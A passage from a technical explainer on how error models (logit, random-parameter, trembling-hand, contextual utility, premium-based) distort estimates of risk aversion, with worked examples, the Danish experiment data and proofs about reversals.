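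The last row of the table depends on CRRA. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, and it also leaves the crossover unchanged, so the trembling-hand and random-parameter predictions stay at 30%. The Fechner prediction changes because the difference in utility grows by a factor of 10^(1−r), which is 3.16 when r = 0.5. The agent therefore makes fewer mistakes at higher stakes. At r = 1 the factor is one and nothing changes. Above r = 1 the difference shrinks, so higher stakes make the agent noisier. At r = 2, for example, an agent that chose X 30% of the time at the original stakes would choose it 48% of the time when the stakes were ten times higher. An agent might well be more careful when more money is at stake, but it's hard to see why a very risk-averse agent should be less careful. (The same feature of CRRA utility can make a Fechner model predict that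 a more risk-averse agent gambles more often.)

### λ has different units in different models

In a Fechner model λ multiplies a difference in utility, but in a random-parameter model it multiplies a difference in r. Apesteguia and Ballester's estimates of λ from the Danish data were 0.275 for the logit model and 2.495 for the random-parameter model. Both models were fitted to the same choices by the same people, so the ninefold difference in λ is not a difference in how precisely people chose.

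Values of λ from two Fechner models may not be comparable either. Utility under CRRA depends on the unit of money, so entering the Danish payoffs in øre (hundredths of a krone) instead of kroner lowers λ by a factor of almost five at the estimated r. Some researchers also leave the division by 1 − r out of the utility function. This has no effect on preferences when r is below 1, but at r = 0.5 it halves every utility and so doubles λ.

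The estimated r also affects the scale of utility. When Apesteguia and Ballester looked only at the most risk-averse fifth of their subjects, the logit λ rose from 0.275 to 128.8, a factor of about 470, while the random-parameter λ barely changed, from 2.5 to 2.7. The logit figure is very imprecise, with a standard error of 117.6, but most of the increase comes from the change of scale. The difference in utility between 100 and 3,850 kroner is about 34 at the estimated r for the whole sample, 0.66, but about 0.2 at the estimate for the most risk-averse fifth, 1.47. Relative to that difference, the logit λ rose by a factor of about three.

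The random-parameter λ is easier to interpret because it describes the spread of r. An estimate of 2.495 implies a standard deviation of about 0.73 around an average r of 0.75, so about 13% of draws of r are below zero, which means risk-seeking. But Apesteguia and Ballester fitted one distribution to all 253 people, so some of that spread must be stable differences between people, and the estimate does not show how much any one person's risk aversion varied.

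### Why one menu cannot separate r from λ

An agent that picks X over $5 in 30% of trials could be slightly risk-averse and quite precise, or very risk-averse and very noisy. In the random-parameter model, r = 0.3 with λ = 7.4, r = 0.5 with λ = 2.7 and r = 1 with λ = 1.0 all give a probability of 30%. In the logit model, the same values of r give 30% when λ is about 1.4, 0.75 and 0.7, respectively. Repeating the question would give a more exact estimate of the 30% but would not narrow down r.

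A second menu with a different crossover solves the problem, as long as the model is right. Suppose that the agent also chooses between X and a sure $3, and picks X six times in ten. The random-parameter formula can be rearranged as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = λ(r* − r),

where p is the probability of choosing X. The left-hand side is −0.85 for the $5 menu and 0.41 for the $3 menu, and the crossovers are 0.185 and 0.462. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 1.25 = 0.277λ, so λ is about 4.5, and putting that back into either equation gives an r of about 0.37. In other words, λ comes from how quickly the agent's choices change as the sure amount changes, and r comes from the point at which it would choose each option half the time.

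The logit model gives nearly the same estimate of r, about 0.36, with a λ of 1.0. The trembling-hand model only narrows r to between 0.19 and 0.46, with a tremble rate of 0.35. The choice between the two smooth models matters little in this example because the agent switches from mostly choosing X to mostly choosing Y between the two menus, which keeps r within a narrow range.

The logit model can badly misestimate r if the menus differ only in their stakes. Suppose a researcher offers X against $5, then multiplies all the payoffs by ten, and the agent chooses X 30% of the time in both cases. Under a random-parameter or trembling-hand model, the second menu adds no information about r, because the crossover is the same. Under the logit model, the utility difference should have grown by a factor of 10^(1−r), so an unchanged choice rate implies that r is exactly 1. Even if the agent were a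 random-parameter agent with r = 0.5, the logit model would fit both menus perfectly and give an estimate of 1. That estimate comes entirely from the assumption that λ stays constant as the stakes rise, not from the agent's avoidance of risk.

A useful set of menus has crossovers above and below the agent's likely r, including some close to it. If the model includes a tremble, the set should also contain some menus in which one option dominates or is far better, because low precision and a high tremble rate can produce much the same choices when the options are close in value.

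Even with a good set of menus, estimating r and λ for one person takes a lot of answers. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox simulated people whose preferences and noise parameters never changed. He estimated each person's parameters from 100 choices and used the estimates to predict 50 choices with different payoffs. The true choice probabilities could have explained 60–70% of the variation between people in how often they chose the safer option. The estimated probabilities explained barely 10%. Counting each person's safe choices in the original 100 gave better predictions, even when the estimated model was the correct one. The count doesn't separate preference from noise, but both also affect the choices it is used to predict.

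A language model does not tire, so a researcher can collect many thousands of answers from it rather than 100. The extra answers help separate r from λ only if the researcher spreads them over menus with different crossovers.

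## Why can a logit model predict that a more risk-averse agent gambles more often?

A more risk-averse agent should never choose the riskier of two lotteries more often than a less risk-averse one. Economists call an error model monotone if it meets this requirement. In *Stochastically more risk averse*, Wilcox showed that logit models with the usual utility functions do not meet it, and Apesteguia and Ballester later proved the same for all the standard Fechner models with CRRA or CARA utility. For a fixed λ, the predicted probability of choosing the riskier lottery falls as r rises to a certain value, then climbs back towards one half as r rises further.

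### X and Y with λ = 1

Lottery X pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1, and Y pays a sure $5. Under CRRA, the difference in utility is

U(X) − U(Y) = [0.9 + 0.1 × 60^(1−r) − 5^(1−r)]/(1−r),

or 0.1 ln 60 − ln 5 when r = 1. For a risk-neutral agent the difference is 6.90 − 5 = 1.90, so a logit model with λ = 1 gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.90)) = 0.87 of choosing X. At r = 2, utility is −1/m, and the payoffs of $1, $5 and $60 have utilities of −1, −0.2 and −0.017. The average for X is −0.902, the difference is −0.902 + 0.2 = −0.702, and the probability of choosing X is 1/(1 + e^0.702) = 0.33.

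The table shows the same calculation for other values of r. For comparison, the last column gives the predictions of a random-parameter model with λ = 2.7, the value used for this menu in the previous section.

| r | U(X) | U(Y) | U(X) − U(Y) | Chooses X, logit | Chooses X, random-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.90 | 5.00 | 1.90 | 87% | 62% |
| 0.32 | 3.70 | 4.39 | −0.69 | 33% | 41% |
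| 0.5 | 3.35 | 4.47 | −1.12 | 25% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 4.71 | 5.98 | −1.27 | 22% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.61 | −1.20 | 23% | 10% |
| 2 | −0.902 | −0.200 | −0.70 | 33% | 0.7% |
| 5 | −0.2250 | −0.0004 | −0.22 | 44% | under 0.001% |

The logit probability of choosing X is lowest, at 22%, when r is about 0.75. An agent with r = 5 would need far better odds than X offers before it gave up a sure $5, yet the model predicts that the agent will choose X 44% of the time. Changing λ would make the curve steeper or flatter but would not move the minimum, because λ multiplies the utility difference by the same number at every r.

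One menu cannot separate r from λ, as the previous section explained. It may not determine r even when λ is known, because the predicted probability of choosing X falls and then rises as r increases. If the agent picks X 33% of the time, r could be about 0.32 or about 2. These are very different risk attitudes, since the certainty equivalent of X is $3.89 at r = 0.32 and $1.11 at r = 2. A second menu can distinguish them. Against a sure $3, the model predicts that the agent chooses X 65% of the time if r is 0.32 and 36% of the time if r is 2.

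The same ambiguity can reverse the ranking of two agents by risk aversion. Suppose one agent has r = 0.5 and another has r = 2, and both follow the logit model exactly. The first picks X 25% of the time and the second 33%. A researcher who assumes that r is below 0.75 will estimate r as 0.5 for the first agent and 0.32 for the second, and will wrongly conclude that the second is less risk-averse.

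An agent that never picks X causes a different problem. If it chooses Y all ten times, the maximum-likelihood estimate of r is 0.75, where the predicted probability of choosing X is lowest. The log-likelihood is −2.5 at r = 0.75 and −5.9 at r = 5, so the ten choices are about thirty times as probable under the lower r. Ten cautious choices in a row therefore count as strong evidence against strong risk aversion.

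### Where the shrinking comes from

The slope of the CRRA utility function at a payoff of m dollars is m^(−r), which gets smaller as r rises for any payoff above $1. Raising r therefore flattens the curve as well as bending it more. The bending changes the agent's preferences. The flattening leaves them unchanged, but in a logit model it has exactly the same effect as lowering λ. As r rises from zero, the bending matters more at first, and the model predicts that the agent will choose Y more often. Eventually the flattening matters more, and the predicted choices become almost random.

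The flattening comes from how economists write the utility function. Keffert and Schweizer (2024) point out in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* that a researcher could multiply u by any positive number that depends on r without changing any preferences, and the utilities might then no longer shrink to zero.

A researcher can do this by accident by changing the unit of money. Entering the payoffs of X and Y in hundreds of dollars turns them into 0.01, 0.60 and 0.05. All are below 1, so a higher r now makes the utility curve steeper. With λ = 1, the predicted probability of choosing X falls from 50% at r = 0 to 23% at r = 1 and to practically zero at r = 2, and it does not turn back up. But this only moves the problem to other menus. If all the payoffs are a hundred times larger, the numbers entered are again 1, 60 and 5, and the model predicts the same curve as in the table.

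Wilcox traces the fault to what "more risk-averse" means. The economist John Pratt worked out the standard definition in 1964, and his theorem concerns ratios of utility differences, not the differences themselves. For the three payoffs here, the relevant ratio is

[u(5) − u(1)]/[u(60) − u(1)],

or the share of the utility gain from $1 to $60 that the agent already gets by moving from $1 to $5. An agent prefers Y if this share is above 0.1, the chance of winning $60. The share is 0.07 at r = 0, 0.18 at r = 0.5, 0.81 at r = 2 and 0.998 at r = 5, so it rises steadily and never turns. Nothing in the theorem implies that U(Y) − U(X) must rise as well, and that difference is what a Fechner model uses.

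One of Wilcox's examples is a choice between a sure £100 and an even chance of £50 or £150. Both options have the same expected value, so every risk-averse agent prefers the £100. With λ = 1, a logit agent chooses the £100 50% of the time at r = 0 and 74% at r = 0.22, the highest rate it reaches. The rate then drops to 66% at r = 0.5, 54% at r = 1 and barely more than 50% at r = 2. For another menu with the same three payoffs, Wilcox tried five ways of scaling CRRA utility, including one that uses logarithms of utility. None made the model monotone with λ held constant.

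### How far the failure extends

Wilcox's demonstration covers logit models and pairs of lotteries with equal expected values. Apesteguia and Ballester consider any pair in which agents with low risk aversion prefer one lottery and agents with high risk aversion prefer the other. They also allow any continuous error distribution, provided the errors for the two options are independent and have the same distribution. Their proofs assume that every payoff is at least one unit of money. This restriction matters, as the change from dollars to hundreds of dollars shows.

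A Fechner model is monotone for X and Y only if U(X) − U(Y) keeps falling as risk aversion r rises, because the probability of choosing X increases with that difference. Under CRRA and CARA, the difference cannot keep falling. At some r the agent prefers Y, so the difference is negative. As r grows without limit, all the utilities approach zero, so the difference must rise back toward zero, and the probability of choosing X rises with it.

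That argument leaves open whether the difference might wobble on the way. A further proposition rules this out at high values of r: beyond some point, the probability of choosing X rises without interruption. The proof relies on an imaginary second agent whose utility function is

v(m) = −∂u(m)/∂r.

Under CRRA, the slope of v is m^(−r) ln m. This is positive for payoffs above 1, so in that range the imaginary agent, whose utility is v, prefers more money to less. As r rises, U(X) − U(Y) changes at a rate equal to the average of v over Y minus its average over X. U(X) − U(Y) therefore rises with r exactly when the imaginary agent prefers Y.

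The imaginary agent's relative risk aversion is r − 1/ln m, which is lower than the real agent's. As r grows, the imaginary agent also becomes extremely risk-averse and judges a lottery almost entirely by its worst payoff. The worst payoff is $1 for X and $5 for Y, so the imaginary agent always prefers Y once r is large enough, which for this menu means above about 0.75.

The turning point also limits the r that a researcher can estimate. With λ fixed, an agent that always chooses Y cannot receive an estimate above the turning point, however risk-averse it is. With several menus, the limit is no higher than the highest turning point. Apesteguia and Ballester describe this as an upper limit on the risk aversion that maximum likelihood can estimate. Their description is a little too strong for agents that sometimes choose X, because an agent that picks X 33% of the time could receive an estimate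 of 2. To receive an estimate of 5, it would have to pick X 44% of the time.

Larger payoffs make the problem worse. As m grows, 1/ln m shrinks, and the imaginary agent's risk aversion approaches that of the real one. The r at which the imaginary agent switches to Y then approaches the r at which the real agent does. Multiplying every payoff in X and Y by the same factor leaves the crossover where it was but lowers the turning point:

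| Riskier option | Sure option | Crossover | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 or $60 | $5 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| $10 or $600 | $50 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| $100 or $6,000 | $500 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| $1,000 or $60,000 | $5,000 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

A better safe option has a similar effect. The turning point falls from about 1.2 when the sure amount is $3 to 0.75 when it is $5. So on the menus where a risk-averse agent has the strongest reason to play safe, the predicted rate of gambling starts to rise again at the lowest level of risk aversion.

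Under CARA, the crossover for X and Y is at an α of about 0.015. The turning point is 0.11 if utility has the form that Apesteguia and Ballester use, (1 − e^(−αm))/α. Leaving out the division by α moves the turning point to about 0.43 without changing any preference. Counting $100 that the agent already owns lowers the turning point from 0.11 to 0.024, so wealth can distort a logit estimate of α even though it doesn't affect CARA preferences.

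Apesteguia and Ballester also consider multiplying all payoffs by a constant under CARA. This divides the turning point by the same constant, and they conclude that the highest α a researcher can estimate approaches zero as payoffs grow. This is less of a problem than it seems, because α is measured per dollar. The crossover falls by the same factor as the turning point, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

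Switching to a different theory of preference does not necessarily help. Apesteguia and Ballester prove a similar result for theories in which the agent overweights or underweights probabilities, provided that the two lotteries have different worst payoffs. The ratio version of the logit model, in which choice probabilities are proportional to utilities, has the same problem under CARA. With λ = 1 and u(m) = 1 − e^(−αm), it predicts that an agent chooses X 29% of the time at α = 0.2 and 47% of the time at α = 2. By contrast, a Fechner model is monotone if the agent values a lottery at its expected payoff minus a coefficient times its variance, because raising the coefficient lowers the value of the higher-variance option by more.

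### Why random-parameter models escape

In a random-parameter model, the choice at each draw depends only on which lottery has the higher utility, not on how much higher it is, so the flattening of CRRA utility has no effect.

Each draw equals r plus a random shock. If a shock makes an agent with a low r prefer Y, the same shock gives an agent with a higher r a higher draw, and that agent must also prefer Y because preference switches from X to Y only once. Raising r can therefore remove shocks that lead to X but cannot add any, which proves monotonicity. In the first table, the probability of choosing X falls from 62% to almost nothing as r rises, and a rate of 33% corresponds to only one value of r, about 0.45.

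The two models also give different results for an agent that always chooses Y. In the random-parameter model, the likelihood of ten Ys keeps rising as r rises, so there is no finite estimate. This is inconvenient, but it correctly indicates that the data provide only a lower limit on r. The logit estimate of 0.75 looks plausible and gives no indication of this.

A trembling-hand model is also monotone if its tremble rate, e, is below one half, because its probability of choosing X drops from 1 − e to e at the crossover and stays there. But monotonicity does not show that a model describes how agents choose. Keffert and Schweizer note that even a model in which the agent picks each option with a fixed probability, whatever its risk aversion, would be monotone.

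### Logit and random-parameter estimates from the same Danish choices

The Danish choices from the previous section show that the problem matters with real data. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, collected them as part of a study of how heavily people discount future payments, and found much lower discount rates once they allowed for risk aversion. An error in r could therefore carry over into the discount rate. (This is a different team from the one that studied cognitive ability in Denmark.)

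The experiment used four price lists of ten rows each. In one list, the riskier gamble paid 3,850 or 100 kroner and the safer one paid 2,000 or 1,600. The chance of the higher payoff rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Of the 253 subjects, 116 answered all 40 rows and the other 137 answered 24. Subjects could also say they were indifferent, which they did in about 5% of cases. Apesteguia and Ballester counted each of these answers as half a choice for each gamble.

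Apesteguia and Ballester calculated the turning point for each of the 36 rows in which neither gamble dominates the other, and found values from −1.7 to 2.3. The random-parameter estimate of r for the whole sample is 0.75, which is past the turning point in 23 of the 36 rows. The estimate for the most risk-averse fifth of the sample is 1.87, which is past the turning point in 35 rows.

One row offers an even chance of 4,500 or 50 kroner against an even chance of 2,500 or 1,000. Apesteguia and Ballester estimated a logit λ of 0.275 for the whole sample. With that λ, and ignoring trembles, the predicted chance of taking the riskier gamble is lowest, at 11%, when risk aversion r is 0.49. It rises to 19% at r = 0.66 and 49% at r = 1.47. Someone who nearly always chooses the safer gamble does not fit the 49% prediction, so a logit model with this λ will assign that person a lower r.

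After fitting both models to the whole sample, Apesteguia and Ballester ranked people by how often they had chosen the riskier gamble, and repeated the estimation for the most risk-averse. Their 2015 working paper gives the following estimates of r, with 95% intervals from 10,000 random resamples of the subjects:

| Subjects | Logit | Random-parameter | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
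| All 253 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.09 (0.07 to 0.13) |
| Most risk-averse half | 1.03 | 1.23 | 0.20 (0.15 to 0.26) |
| Most risk-averse quarter | 1.37 | 1.70 | 0.33 (0.22 to 0.48) |
| Most risk-averse fifth | 1.47 | 1.87 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.61) |

The logit estimate is lower in every row, and the gap widens as the subjects become more risk-averse, as the theory predicts. A second way of ranking people gave a similar result, with estimates of 1.40 and 1.77 for the most risk-averse fifth. (Both rankings use the same choices as the estimates themselves, so they probably pick out some people whose errors happened to favour the safer gamble. That would affect the estimates from both models.)

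The same experiment also included choices between earlier and later payments, which provide a check. A Fechner model can also be non-monotone in the discount rate, but for these payments the lowest turning point is an annual rate of 425%, far above any plausible value. If non-monotonicity causes the gap in the risk estimates, the two models should give similar discount rates, and they do. Assuming risk neutrality, the logit model gives an annual rate of 27% and the random-parameter model 26%, a difference well within the margin of error.

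These results are good evidence that the choice of error model changes the estimate of r in the predicted direction. They are weaker evidence that the logit estimate is the wrong one, because nobody knows the subjects' true risk aversion. The gap between the two estimates reflects a bias in the logit estimate only if the random-parameter model is closer to the truth. Apesteguia and Ballester describe the logit estimates as biased in the working paper, but in the abstract of the 2018 *Journal of Political Economy* version they write more cautiously that such models "could yield biased estimations".

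The size of the gap also depends heavily on λ. In the table, each group has its own λ, and the much higher logit λ of the more risk-averse groups offsets much of the shrinkage in utility. Apesteguia and Ballester also ran the estimation with λ fixed at its whole-sample value. The logit estimate for the most risk-averse half was then 0.69, against 1.27 for the random-parameter model, and for the most risk-averse fifth it was 0.71, against 1.92. With a shared λ, the logit estimate for the most risk-averse fifth is therefore almost the same as for the average Dane. Researchers also assume a shared λ when they give several agents the same value and then rank them by r. However, Conte and Hey (2026) argue in *REDRUM* that the distortion is real only under restrictive assumptions about the noise.

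## Can the logit model be repaired?

The logit model goes wrong because the utility difference between two lotteries shrinks towards zero as r rises. Economists have proposed rescaling that difference, letting λ grow to offset the shrinking, measuring the difference in dollars instead of utility, and giving up CRRA. They disagree about how much repair the model needed.

### Dividing by the range of the menu

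Wilcox keeps CRRA but divides the utility difference by the utility range of the menu, which is the gap between the utilities of its best and worst payoffs:

P(X over Y) = F(λ[U(X) − U(Y)]/[u(best) − u(worst)]).

Wilcox calls this model contextual utility. It assumes that people judge a difference against the range of payoffs on the menu, so the same difference seems smaller when the range is wider.

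For lottery X ($60 with probability 0.1, otherwise $1) and lottery Y (a sure $5), the best payoff is $60 and the worst is $1. The scaled difference then simplifies to

0.1 − [u(5) − u(1)]/[u(60) − u(1)].

The fraction is the ratio from Pratt's theorem, and it always rises with r. The scaled difference therefore falls, from 0.03 at r = 0 to −0.08 at r = 0.5 and −0.71 at r = 2, so the model is monotone. The same argument works for any menu with three payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten does not change the scaled difference, because it multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

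With four or more payoffs, the scaled difference depends on several ratios, which can move it in opposite directions. Keffert and Schweizer give a counterexample in which one lottery pays $2, $3, $8 or $10 with equal probability and the other pays $4 or $7 with equal probability. With λ = 10, the predicted chance of choosing the first, riskier lottery falls to 6.5% when r is about 5.5, then climbs towards 7.6% as r grows further. This failure is small compared with that of the ordinary logit model, whose predicted chance for the same pair stops falling at an r of about 0.95 and then climbs to 50%. Keffert and Schweizer also found that contextual utility is monotone on all the menus in the Danish experiment, even though most of them have four payoffs.

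A less obvious problem is that the utility range depends on the extreme payoffs, however unlikely they are. Suppose an agent with r = 0.5 chooses X over Y 30% of the time, and the researcher adds a one-in-a-million chance of $6,000 to X. The extra chance is worth almost nothing, but it makes the utility range about eleven times wider, and the model predicts that the agent will choose X 48% of the time. People may well be sensitive to the range of payoffs, but probably not to that extent.

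Wilcox found that contextual utility explained the choices in Hey and Orme's data as well as or better than the other error models, with its clearest advantage in prediction. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one data set.

### Estimating λ together with r

Conte and Hey see no need for a new model. They argue that the ordinary logit model works if the researcher estimates λ jointly with r instead of fixing it in advance. Part of their argument rests on how CRRA utility differences change when a researcher multiplies every payoff by t:

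U(tX) − U(tY) = t^(1−r)[U(X) − U(Y)].

The choice probabilities depend only on λ times this difference. If the researcher replaces λ with λt^(r−1), the two factors cancel and every predicted probability stays the same. This works for every value of r, so the best-fitting r does not change either. Under CARA, adding c dollars to every payoff multiplies the difference by e^(−αc), and rescaling λ cancels that factor in the same way. A researcher who estimates λ and α jointly under CARA therefore does not need to know the background wealth implicit in a language model's choices.

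λ can absorb the factor only if all the menus share it. Take the earlier example of an agent that picks X 30% of the time against a sure $5 and 60% of the time against a sure $3, which gives a logit estimate of about 0.36 for r. Now suppose the researcher presents the second menu at ten times the stakes, so that X pays $600 or $10 against a sure $30, and the agent still picks X 60% of the time. Its preferences under CRRA could be exactly the same, but a logit model with a single λ now gives an r of about 0.42. Giving each level of stakes its own λ removes the distortion, but the researcher then has three numbers to estimate and needs at least three menus.

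Simulations by Conte and Hey (2026) lead to the same conclusion. Imposing one error scale on tasks whose utilities are on different scales can distort the estimates. Letting the size of the noise vary to a limited degree (heteroskedasticity) makes them stable again.

Joint estimation also removes the ceiling of 0.75 on the estimate of r for an agent that always chooses Y over X. *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model* (Conte and Hey, 2018) considers an agent that chooses Y both on this menu and on another where the chance of $60 is 0.3 and the crossover is 0.80. When λ is free, the likelihood has no peak at a moderate r. The paper places the maximum at infinite r and infinite λ, but every r above 0.80 fits perfectly as λ grows, so the data correctly give only a lower limit on r.

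The 2018 paper also tests whether each error model can recover the truth. Conte and Hey took the logit and random-parameter estimates from the Danish data, treated each in turn as the true model, and generated 1,000 artificial sets of choices on the same menus. They then fitted both models to every set. The average estimates of r were:

| Model that generated the choices | True r | Logit estimate | Random-parameter estimate |
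|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.696 |
| Random-parameter | 0.752 | 0.676 | 0.752 |

Each model recovers r only when it is the true model. Conte and Hey conclude that the logit model is safe to use and that its lower estimate on the real data is not evidence of bias.

Their own figures are less favourable to the logit model than this suggests. The real choices gave estimates of 0.66 and 0.75, close to the second row of the table. If the logit model were true, the random-parameter estimate should be about 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.015 between simulations, so 0.75 would be nearly four standard deviations too high. The comparison is only suggestive, because the simulations treat the 253 subjects as copies of one agent, and real differences between people could produce the same pattern. For the same reason, the simulations don't test what happens when one λ is fitted to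 agents with very different values of r.

Conte and Hey also argue that the non-monotonicity is a real property of CRRA preferences, which the logit model captures and the random-parameter model misses. This is hard to accept, because rescaling the utility function changes how the utility differences behave but doesn't change the preferences.

### Measuring the difference in dollars

Keffert and Schweizer agree that the ordinary logit model has a problem, but think its critics demanded monotonicity for too many pairs of lotteries. In one of their examples, the riskier lottery pays $4, $9 or $12 with equal probability. The safer one pays $4 with probability 1/3 and $10 with probability 2/3. Under CRRA, agents with r above 4.91 prefer the safer lottery. But an agent with a very large r cares almost only about the worst payoff, which is $4 in both, so it is nearly indifferent. If agents make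 more mistakes when they are nearly indifferent, this agent should choose almost at random. A model that predicts this isn't necessarily wrong, and the pair may be a poor test of risk aversion.

Keffert and Schweizer measure the strength of a preference by a compensating premium, π, which is the sum that would make the less attractive lottery as good as the other if added to each of its payoffs. In the example with the shared $4, the premium peaks at r = 6 and then declines. They require monotonicity only for pairs whose premium never declines as r rises. These pairs include every choice between a lottery and a sure amount. Under CRRA and CARA, they also include pairs of two-payoff lotteries with the same probabilities if the safer lottery's payoffs are closer together. Most experiments on risk aversion use menus of these kinds.

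The ordinary logit model fails the weaker requirement too, even for X and Y. Keffert and Schweizer therefore add the noise to the premium π instead of to utility, so the probability of choosing Y is F(λπ), where π is negative if the agent prefers X. For an agent with r = 0.5, the premium is $1.60, because X becomes as good as $5 when each of its payoffs rises by that amount. The premium is −$1.90 at r = 0, $2.77 at r = 1 and $3.54 at r = 2. As r increases, it approaches $4, the gap between the worst payoffs of X and Y.

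The table shows the predicted chance of choosing X under three models, with λ set so that each gives 30% at r = 0.5.

| r | Ordinary logit (λ = 0.75) | Contextual utility (λ = 10.2) | Premium-based (λ = 0.53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 58% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.07% | 13% |
| 5 | 46% | 0.01% | 11% |

Both repairs make the probability of choosing X fall over the whole range of risk aversion, but they give different predictions for very risk-averse agents. The premium-based model never predicts a rate below about 11% at these stakes, because the premium cannot exceed $4 and the noise is also in dollars. At ten times the stakes, the premium is ten times larger and the noise is unchanged, so the agent with r = 0.5 would choose X only 0.02% of the time. The model in effect assumes that someone who misjudges a $5 choice by a dollar or two would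 misjudge a $5 million choice by the same amount.

A simpler way to work in dollars is to add noise to each lottery's certainty equivalent. Under CARA, this gives the same choice probabilities as the premium-based model. Under CRRA, Keffert and Schweizer found that this model is non-monotone on 36 of the 40 Danish menus, and the other four offer only sure amounts. This affected the estimate for one participant, whose choices implied an r above 1.16 on three price lists and between 0.15 and 0.65 on the fourth. The premium-based and random-parameter estimates were close to 1, but the certainty-equivalent estimate was 3.23.

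### One noise level for everyone, or one each

Keffert and Schweizer then used the Danish choices to test how much the noise assumptions matter. They estimated r separately for each of the 253 people with five models: ordinary logit, contextual utility, noisy certainty equivalents, the premium-based model and the random-parameter model. All five used CRRA and included a tremble. Each model had a homoskedastic version, in which everyone shared one λ and one tremble rate, and a heteroskedastic version, in which each person had their own.

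The two versions of the ordinary logit model gave very different estimates of r. The homoskedastic version kept every estimate between −1 and 1. The two versions agreed to within 0.2 for only 89 people, compared with at least 199 for each of the other four models. The heteroskedastic logit estimates also broadly agreed with those of the other models.

These results support Conte and Hey on the main practical point. Of the ten combinations, Keffert and Schweizer advise against only one, the ordinary logit model with the same noise for everyone. But the agreement between models is weak evidence, because all five assume CRRA and could share its errors. The estimates are also reliable only for r between about −1.8 and 2.2, the range that the menus' crossovers cover. Outside that range, they depend more on each model's formula than on the choices. Nobody answered more than 40 questions, which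 is little data for estimating three parameters per person.

No model fitted best for everyone. In the heteroskedastic versions, the premium-based model had the highest likelihood for 104 people, the random-parameter model for 102 and the ordinary logit model for 99, counting ties for every model involved. In the homoskedastic versions, the ordinary logit model came first for only 32 people, compared with 63 for noisy certainty equivalents and 60 for contextual utility. (The paper's text puts contextual utility first, but its table does not.)

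### Anne and Bob

Sung and Wincelberg (2026) prove in *Risk Aversion Reversals* that a separate λ for each agent does not fix the logit model, even if it fixes the estimates. They define a reversal as a case in which the more risk-averse of two agents chooses the safer option less often. They look for reversals only where the two options have the same expected value and one is more spread out, so that every risk-averse agent prefers the safer one.

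In their example, two agents follow a probit model. Anne has r = 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.5. Bob has r = 0.3 and a noise variance of 1, so he is less risk-averse and noisier. Each chooses between a sure amount and a coin flip, first at the original stakes and then with every payoff tripled.

| Sure amount | Coin flip | Anne chooses safe | Bob chooses safe | Anne, tripled | Bob, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
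| $8 | $4 or $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| $10 | $4 or $16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| $14 | $6 or $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

Anne is more cautious on every menu at the original stakes, and Bob is more cautious on every menu once the stakes triple. The reason is the scaling factor t^(1−r). Multiplying the payoffs by k multiplies Anne's utility differences by k^0.2 and Bob's by k^0.7, so Bob's grow faster by a factor of k^0.5. On the first menu, Anne's difference divided by the standard deviation of her noise is 0.241, and Bob's is 0.172. Bob overtakes her when

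k^0.5 = 0.241/0.172 = 1.40,

or k = 1.96, which puts the sure amount at a little under $16. On the other two menus, he overtakes her at k = 1.65 and k = 1.16.

Making Anne more precise raises the amount at which the reversal begins but does not prevent it. If the standard deviation of her noise were ten times smaller, k^0.5 would have to be ten times larger and k a hundred times larger, so the reversal on the first menu would begin at a sure amount of about $1,570. In general, if the agents have coefficients a and b, with a greater than b, the ratio of their differences grows as k^(a−b) and eventually exceeds any fixed ratio of noise levels.

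Sung and Wincelberg consider this behaviour implausible. They cite a 2017 experiment by David Bruner, which found that more risk-averse people chose the riskier of two such options less often. This finding is evidence against a general pattern of reversals, but the experiment did not directly test how two people's choices change when the stakes triple.

### Letting the noise take any shape

Anne and Bob both have normally distributed noise, but Sung and Wincelberg show that reversals also occur when each agent has its own error curve F, provided the curves are smooth and rising. They start with a pair of options for which Bob's utility difference is many times larger than Anne's. They then replace the risky option with a lottery that usually pays the same as the safe option and occasionally pays like the original risky one. If it pays like the risky one 1% of the time, both utility differences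 shrink to a hundredth of their size, and the ratio between them stays the same. Any smooth curve is nearly straight close to zero, so if the ratio is large enough to outweigh the difference between the two curves' slopes there, Bob must choose the safe option more often than Anne.

On menus like this, both agents choose almost at random, so the reversal might be as small as 50.2% against 50.1%. The proof shows that reversals must exist, but not that they must be large enough to notice. The reversals in the Anne and Bob table are much larger because both agents have the same type of noise.

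Their main theorem lets the noise depend on the menu as well as the agent, as long as similar menus have similar noise, and reversals are still unavoidable under CRRA and CARA. The theorem also covers noise added to certainty equivalents, and therefore Keffert and Schweizer's premium-based model under CARA. But these models don't have the problem that Anne and Bob illustrate. Under CRRA, certainty equivalents and premiums both grow in proportion to the stakes, whatever the agent's r, so an agent that is more cautious on one menu remains more cautious when every payoff triples. The reversals must come from other pairs, and Keffert and Schweizer would argue that near-indifference is reasonable for some of them.

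The theorem does not apply to two models because their noise can jump between very similar menus. In the trembling-hand model, the jump occurs at the point of indifference. This model produces no reversals as long as the more risk-averse agent does not tremble more. In contextual utility, the jump occurs when a menu gains an extreme payoff with a tiny probability, as in the $6,000 example. Contextual utility therefore needs a separate counterexample, such as Keffert and Schweizer's.

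### Utility functions without reversals

Sung and Wincelberg conclude that researchers should change the utility function. Their test uses the function's second derivative, u″, which measures how sharply it curves. If A is more risk-averse than B, reversals can be avoided exactly when the ratio u_B″/u_A″ stays below some fixed number at every payoff.

To see why this works, suppose the ratio never exceeds k. Then the function k × u_A − u_B is concave, which means that it bends downwards like the utility of a risk-averse agent. Its average is therefore at least as high for the safer option as for the riskier one. Rearranging gives

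k[U_A(safe) − U_A(risky)] ≥ U_B(safe) − U_B(risky).

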